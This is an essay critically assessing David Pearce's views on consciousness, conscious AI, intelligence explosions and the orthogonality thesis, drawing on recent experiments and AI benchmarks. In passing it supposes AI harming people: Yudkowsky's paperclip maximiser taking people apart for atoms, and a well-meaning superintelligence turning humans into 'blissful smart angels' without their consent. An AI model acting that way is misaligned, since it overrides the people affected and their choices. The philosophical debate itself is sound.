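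The conjecture is also Pearce's reply to Chalmers's argument from structural mismatch. Chalmers points out that the structure of a person's visual field looks very different from her brain's. Pearce answers that our instruments, which resolve milliseconds, are too slow, and that a perfect match would appear at timescales below a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). So far his main reason for expecting a match is that physicalism, as he understands it, would otherwise be false.

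### The proposed test

In the experiment Pearce describes, researchers would train a network of neurons growing in a dish to recognise several inputs, and record which neurons fire together for each one. They would then look for quantum interference at timescales below a femtosecond. Pearce predicts that the interference will involve all the neurons that fire together for a given input, and no others.

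Two outcomes would refute Pearce. Interference might be absent because superposition breaks down in neural tissue, as Penrose and Hameroff's theory implies, or it might involve the wrong neurons and so be noise. Pearce says either result would defeat his attempt to save physicalism. It would also remove his main argument against conscious computers, because brains would then achieve binding without the one feature he says computers lack.

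A failure to find interference would be hard to interpret, since the apparatus might be too crude. Even a partial match wouldn't prove much. Ions move most in firing neurons, so we might expect brief quantum effects to be concentrated there whatever consciousness is. Pearce needs interference between separate neurons, which is much harder to detect. He says he tried to design a version of the experiment with mini-brains but found the technicalities "too daunting".

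The best recent interference experiments show how far away the test is. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, sent clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms through three ultraviolet laser gratings. Each cluster was about 8 nanometres wide, and its position was spread over more than ten times that width. Its mass was above 170,000 daltons, more than that of most proteins. Particles on classical paths can also make striped patterns, so the team varied the power of the middle laser and found that the stripes' contrast followed the quantum prediction rather than the classical one. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *Publication in Nature!* (2026).

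By the team's own measure of how severely an experiment tests quantum theory, this beat the previous record by a factor of ten. Other experiments have put much heavier objects into superposition, including a 16-microgram vibrating crystal, but over a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. These results are mildly encouraging for Pearce, who assumes that superposition never breaks down, but a similar experiment on a neuron is still not feasible. A human cell has roughly a hundred trillion atoms. The sodium clusters came from a source at −196°C and kept their coherence for about a hundredth of a second because they were flying through an almost perfect vacuum, whereas neurons need warm salt water to work.

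### Whether superposition would bind anything

Suppose one neuron signals "red" and another signals "square". In quantum mechanics, the state in which both fire is |red⟩|square⟩. This is a joint state with no superposition, like the one in Tegmark's paper in which an observer is happy and a particle's spin points up. A superposition, leaving out the constants, would be something like |red⟩|not square⟩ + |not red⟩|square⟩, which is no closer to the experience of a red square. Pearce quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who wrote that a superposed state has properties "in some vague way intermediate" between those of the original states, but a red square isn't halfway between redness and squareness.

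Entanglement would suit Pearce better. In the state |red⟩|square⟩ + |not red⟩|not square⟩, the pair of neurons has a definite quantum state but neither neuron has one of its own, so the whole is more than a list of its parts. But half of this state describes seeing nothing. Entanglement also spreads, because decoherence is entanglement with the surroundings. Pearce accepts that the whole universe may be one superposition but denies that it is a mind. He relies on decoherence to mark where one mind ends, but he hasn't shown that this boundary would enclose the neurons for a red square rather than some arbitrary clump of ions.

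Even if superposition can bind, its short timescale is a problem for Pearce's view. He calls this "the big argument" against it and grants that states this brief might be nothing but "psychotic" noise. To explain why they would be orderly, he appeals to quantum Darwinism, the physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of how the classical world emerges. In this theory, an object's interaction with its environment makes many copies of information about some of its states and rapidly scrambles others, so observers find only the robust ones. Pearce suggests that the same selection favours useful superpositions in the brain.

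Zurek's theory seems to imply the opposite. In it, definite states such as "firing" or "resting" survive, while the environment eliminates superpositions of them. Distance is also a problem. Light travels about three trillionths of a metre in 10⁻²⁰ seconds, less than the width of an atom, while the neurons that respond to colour and movement can be centimetres apart. Nothing could pass between them within one of Pearce's frames, and any coherence left over from earlier contact should have disappeared long before. Pearce leaves the mechanism to future molecular research. He says he would love to read a paper called "Quantum Darwinism in the CNS" but isn't capable of writing it.

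Chips contain brief superpositions too. Pearce replies that the program doesn't depend on them, just as a game of chess doesn't depend on the quantum states of the pawns. That is fair, but most neuroscientists would say the same about superpositions in neurons. His claim that a dreamlessly sleeping brain is effectively a pack of classical neurons is even harder to defend. A sleeping brain is about as warm and salty as a waking one, so Tegmark's decoherence estimates apply to both. If superpositions exist in waking brains, sleeping brains and chips, only their organisation can distinguish minds from zombies, and functionalists also think that organisation is what matters.

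Functionalists can say that colour and shape are bound when the brain can use them together, for example to reach for the red cup and not the blue one. They might add that a video-game character appears as a single figure although its code is scattered through a computer's memory. Pearce replies that the character's unity exists only in the player's mind. He is right about the character, but his reply doesn't explain what the player's unity consists of.

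Chalmers poses a harder case for Pearce, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour wouldn't change, so she would still insist she felt fine even if her experience were fading. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that her experience would probably remain. Pearce could reply that the chips would fail, because he thinks binding performs useful functions that classical parts can't. That reply would commit him to a prediction that doctors might one day test without an interferometer.

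### The debate over conscious AI

In late 2025 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a large group that included Chalmers published a method for assessing AI systems. They look for features that are important in leading theories of consciousness, and take functionalism as a working assumption. When Scott Alexander wrote about the paper, Pearce praised his analysis but predicted that "no classical digital computer with existing architectures will ever wake up". He added that any theory of consciousness should explain binding and make a new prediction that critics would accept as a test.

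The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that today's AI is conscious, but he doesn't appeal to quantum mechanics. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A computer's software can move to another machine, whereas what a neuron does is tied to its metabolism and to keeping itself alive. Seth and Pearce would both worry more about lab-grown brain tissue than about a chatbot. But Seth's view gives no reason to think that superfluid helium has experiences, and the failure of Pearce's experiment wouldn't refute it. Seth's view is also incomplete, because nobody has shown which features of life are necessary for experience, or why.

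Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, takes a more agnostic position in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (January 2026). He warns that many people will wrongly see a human-like companion in a chatbot. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings, so their talk of feelings is poor evidence that they have any. Different data centres may also handle successive replies in what seems to be one conversation. Pearce would agree. But Birch also thinks AI systems could have some very alien form of consciousness, perhaps in brief flickers as they generate text. He thinks no current theory is good enough to rule this out, whereas Pearce rules it out using a theory that no one has tested.

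In the Berkeley slides, Pearce calls the insentience of AI "architecturally hardwired", but he also says that he probably talks nonsense about consciousness, as most people do. He asks his audience to believe him about digital zombies only if and when experiments vindicate his "Schrödinger's neurons" conjecture. By that standard, nobody should believe him yet, and his arguments don't justify treating digital suffering as impossible.

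## Pearce's case against an intelligence explosion in software

A machine that felt nothing could still outthink everyone alive, and many people who worry about AI expect one to. Their argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last thing people ever needed to invent, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

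Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that software able to rewrite its own code would be docile. He thinks it could surpass human intelligence very quickly and then pursue whatever goal it happened to have. The usual illustration is a "paperclip maximiser", a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and takes people apart for their atoms.

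In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce also expects an intelligence explosion, but one driven by people and software improving each other. People would use software to find and test changes to their own genes. The changes would make them cleverer, so they would write better software and choose better changes. In *An Organic Singularity*, he calls this "co-evolution" and contrasts it with the "replacement" that Yudkowsky fears and the "fusion" that the inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to, in which people upload their minds to computers.

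By 2024, in *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, Pearce was describing superintelligence in the full sense as the sum of "zombie" superintelligence, brain chips and genetically rewritten biological minds. So he agrees that software will surpass people at a great deal, but he disagrees with Good and Yudkowsky about how much of superintelligence software leaves out.

### What he counts as intelligence

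Pearce gives six criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence, which he calls provisional:

1. It binds separate features into one experienced scene, and so runs a real-time simulation of its surroundings.
2. It has a self, or something equivalent, that the intelligence belongs to.
3. It can take other minds' perspectives, including nested ones such as "he believes that she hopes that they fear".
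4. It can tell what matters from what is trivial.
5. It can explore and reason within many kinds of consciousness, such as dreams, psychedelic states and whatever bats experience when they echolocate.
6. It can follow rules, spot patterns and do mathematics.

Pearce calls the last ability "autistic" intelligence, which describes autistic people poorly. "Formal intelligence" is a clearer term. He says faster computers clearly advance formal intelligence, but the picture is "murkier" for everything else on the list.

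Nothing without experience could meet Pearce's criteria about binding and exploring consciousness, however capable it was. If he is right about digital computers, they fail by definition. He can define intelligence this way, since he says any definition of it is partly a stipulation, but his definition doesn't make a machine any less dangerous. Elsewhere in the essay he uses the more common definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, experience matters only if it helps an agent achieve its goals, and we can test whether machines can do so without it.

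His case combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- Software cannot understand experience.
- Software will struggle with real-time perception, social understanding and improving itself.
- A mind that fully grasped others' pain would not wantonly cause it.

Only the claim about what software will struggle with makes predictions that we can compare with the AI of 2026.

### Cars, conversation and proofs

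Pearce expected perception to be a major obstacle. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, yet the brain's picture of the world lags behind events by only a few dozen milliseconds. He credited this to binding, which he thinks is a quantum effect. He argued that a classical computer doing the same job would have to search an exponentially growing number of possibilities, and that even the fastest would be "grinding away until Doomsday". He contrasted AlphaDog, a clumsy four-legged robot, with a bumblebee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed.

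Driverless cars now do much of what Pearce thought infeasible. He expected machines to fail in "open-field contexts", and a busy city street seems to be one. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Waymo was studying its own cars, so the finding calls for some caution, but no exponential search has stopped them from driving.

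Waymo's failures give Pearce a little support. In November California barred the company's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most human drivers would have understood what the officers were doing. But the car's trouble seems to have been interpreting an unusual situation rather than seeing it fast enough.

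Pearce also suggests that binding might explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that algebra is easy for machines but a toddler's physical skills are hard. A simpler explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had hardly any time to refine our ability to do algebra, so we notice the effort of algebra and overlook how difficult perception and movement are.

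Pearce also argued that an unfeeling machine would struggle to understand people. It could try to predict a person by calculating what every atom in her would do, but he reasoned that this would take longer than the age of the universe. Otherwise it would have to rely on crude regularities, such as Fred's daily walk to the bus stop. Language models also rely on regularities, but the ones they learn from a vast body of human writing are much subtler.

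Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. One question asks what Michael should do when a colleague steals his idea and is congratulated for it. The correct answer is to talk to his boss. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies. Street and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested models on nested beliefs of the kind Pearce lists. GPT-4 outscored adults on the questions with six levels of nesting, the most in the test.

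Test scores can overstate this ability. In *SimpleToM*, Gu and colleagues (2024) told models about a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. The models generally recognised that she couldn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for the can. Newer models may do better. Despite this weakness, "mind-blind" is no longer a good description of how such software behaves.

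Pearce also argued that a computer has no self to improve, so we are projecting when we talk of AI improving itself. But a program doesn't need a self for this, only some measure of how good it is and a way to make changes. One such measure is pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR studied OpenAI's record of how well its models predict the company's own code. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

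That figure doesn't separate AI's contribution to the gain from the OpenAI staff's, so it isn't evidence that Good's explosion has begun. But it does count against the idea that progress would stall because AI lacks a self.

Mathematics is a weaker test, because Pearce always expected software to excel at it. OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle.

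The proof bears on Pearce's criterion of being able to tell what matters from what is trivial. He illustrates this ability by contrasting Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, with savants who can name the weekday of any date. Judging by the proof, OpenAI's models are closer to Perelman, although human mathematicians had already decided that the conjecture the models settled was important.

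### What the tests leave open

None of this shows that software can understand experience. The tests record what a system does, and a system could do all of it without feeling anything. Pearce imagines a tribe of people blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and he can't persuade the others that anything important has happened, because they have no concepts for it. A clever member of the tribe could learn all about wavelengths and pass an exam on colour, but she still wouldn't know what red looks like. Pearce thinks a language model is in her position for every experience, including pain.

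Philosophers disagree about whether she lacks knowledge of a fact or only an ability, such as imagining red. Her exam results don't settle the matter. But if no performance could count against Pearce's claim, we can't use it to predict that machines will perform badly.

In 2012, Pearce wrote that to surpass people in every field, AI would have to understand how they think and talk about consciousness, and that there was no evidence digital computers could ever be programmed to do so. But in his 2025 posts on HedWeb, he says that AI "can already talk more intelligently about consciousness than almost all sentient beings".

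Pearce rates language models highly in other ways. In 2024 he called digital zombies "idiots savants" but expected AI to soon surpass people in speed, memory and capacity to learn. A year later he wrote that on most subjects he would trust Grok or ChatGPT over more than 99.99 per cent of humans. This year he admitted that the rise of transformers, the design behind these models, took him completely by surprise. He also allows that future versions of Claude may have a functional equivalent of introspection richer than our own.

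Pearce has not changed his mind about whether software feels anything. In effect, he has dropped much of his claim that software will struggle but kept his claim that it cannot understand experience. He had hedged from the start. In 2012 he said that his argument for the superiority of biological minds "isn't decisive", and that it was safest to be agnostic about whether robots would ever match people's perception and social skill.

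Pearce still draws some reassurance from AI systems' lack of conscious experience. In the 2025 posts he doubts that "ignoramus AI" threatens to wipe out life, and says that people who fear it must first show that consciousness makes no difference to general intelligence. They don't need to show that, because consciousness could do a great deal for animals while machines get the same results in another way, as Stockfish does at chess. Pearce quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether a computer can think was like asking whether a submarine can swim, but a submarine can sink a ship whether or not its movement counts as swimming.

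### Would a mind that felt your pain be kind?

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the view that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. Pearce grants that it looks plausible, since some sociopaths do well on IQ tests. His argument against it is roughly this:

1. Agony makes whoever feels it want it to stop.
2. Nobody fully understands a feeling without representing how it feels.
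3. So a mind that fully understood everyone's agony would want all of it to stop.

Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people who see someone else get hurt feel it in their own bodies. He argues that a superintelligence with a perfected version of this would know your pain as its own, and so couldn't wantonly hurt you.

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2013 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, a guide to theories of rational choice. Yudkowsky had read Pearce at sixteen and once held a similar view, but by then he thought it was confused. He gave the example of a paperclip maximiser, a machine that accurately models which actions lead to which outcomes and always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Learning about happiness improves the machine's model but does not change its rule for choosing.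 It could predict exactly how much Pearce wants happiness, and why he writes about it, without caring about happiness at all.

Pearce replied that such a machine would not have understood happiness or pain. Anyone whom torture doesn't profoundly disturb, he said, "simply hasn't understood it". He thought that discovering what pain is like would transform the maximiser's picture of the world, and he couldn't see how its goals would survive. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard Pearce doesn't understand a mind that finds paperclips supremely compelling, or he would be making paperclips himself. Pearce saw no reason to think that anything apart from pleasure and pain could feel valuable in that way. He may be right, but the maximiser only has to count paperclips, which doesn't require finding anything valuable.

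Another commenter pointed out that part of the dispute is over the word "understand". Yudkowsky is right if understanding someone means being able to model and predict her, while Pearce has a better case if it means sharing her feelings. Even then, Pearce's argument has a gap, because a maximiser might simulate a suffering person in such detail that part of the machine suffered, yet carry on as before unless that part controlled the machine's behaviour.

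A similar gap remains even for a mind that feels everything as a whole. If your pain hurts me, I have a reason to stop it hurting me, and helping you is only one way to do that. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Among students who thought she was unlike them, most agreed if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but most declined if they could leave. A superintelligence could also avoid the pain by leaving, or by editing out its own synaesthesia. Pearce can reply that it would then no longer be full-spectrum, which is true by his definition but gives it no reason to stay full-spectrum.

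The premise that agony motivates whoever feels it is also less simple than it looks. Pearce himself told Yudkowsky that drugs acting on the brain's opioid system can produce bliss without desire. Some people with brain damage have pain asymbolia, in which they feel pain but don't mind it. Pearce could reply that pain nobody minds isn't agony. That seems right, but he would then need to show that a superintelligence couldn't understand our agony through a milder or more detached state of its own.

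Even if the argument is sound, people might not survive. Pearce finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want humans around in their present form, and suggests that it might turn a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". Many people would regard that as death. Pearce's use of "wantonly" rules out cruelty and neglect, but not a drastic, well-meant change that nobody asked for.

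The argument also doesn't apply to digital AI, which Pearce thinks can't feel anyone's pain. He concedes that unconscious AI could be dangerous. Someone might program it to convert the world into pure bliss or into "dolorium", matter arranged for maximum suffering, and it would not understand the significance of either. He also believes that people could build unfeeling AI to treat sentient beings well. Both possibilities assume that such a machine's goals depend on how people build it, not on how intelligent it is. Pearce therefore more or less accepts the orthogonality thesis for the kind of AI that companies are making.

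### How fast people could change

A loop of self-improvement is explosive only if each round is short. For changes that children inherit, each round lasts one human generation. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang et al., 2023) puts the average at about 27 years.

The polygenic scores that companies use to screen embryos also cover cognitive ability, but the gains are small. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that the top-scoring embryo would on average have an IQ about 2.5 points higher than the average embryo from the same parents. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was advertising gains of more than six points. Suppose a family wanted to gain 30 points, roughly the distance from an average person to the top 2 or 3 per cent:

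30 ÷ 2.5 = 12 generations, or about 320 years

30 ÷ 6 = 5 generations, or about 135 years

Both figures are optimistic, because they depend on everyone who marries into the family having made the same choices, and on the scores staying accurate for people far outside the range researchers used to develop them. Pearce himself wrote in 2012 that inherited gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", and denied that they would amount to a "Biosingularity".

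He puts more hope in adults who edit their own genes. His example builds on a 1999 experiment in which Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory. The mice learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might therefore add a variant that raises the pain threshold, and then have to manage that variant's side effects. Pearce admits that the complications "soon snowball" but expects software to keep track of them.

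Pearce predicted that by about 2030 do-it-yourself gene-editing kits would cost almost nothing and health-conscious people would know their own genomes fairly well. This has held up better than most of his forecasts. Genetic tests are cheap, and hobbyists can buy kits for editing bacteria. CRISPR made editing far easier than he could have known, and he added a mention of it to the web version after the chapter appeared in print. But no one has made an adult more intelligent by gene editing. In 2017 the biohacker Josiah Zayner injected himself with CRISPR to make his muscles grow, with no visible effect, and later said he regretted doing it in public.

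Pearce also points out that proper trials of enhancement in long-lived humans would take decades, and he expects biohackers to go ahead without them. But someone who skips the trial and edits a gene for memory still has to wait to learn whether the edit works and what else it does, and can't sensibly choose the next edit until then. Software developers, by contrast, can test a change in hours and undo it if it fails.

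AI might speed up the design of edits. Pearce hopes it will do for genes what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did for the study of proteins, and he now wonders whether suffering could end this century. But as software improves, waiting for results in humans would take up a larger share of each round, so the biological half of his loop would fall further behind the digital half.

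His own view of lab-grown neurons suggests that superintelligence might get round this without enhanced people, though it would still need biology. This year he wrote that digital AI could have a "sentient module" of living brain cells attached. The AI would still feel nothing, but he thinks a sophisticated enough module could in principle do anything a sentient mind can do, including explore new kinds of experience.
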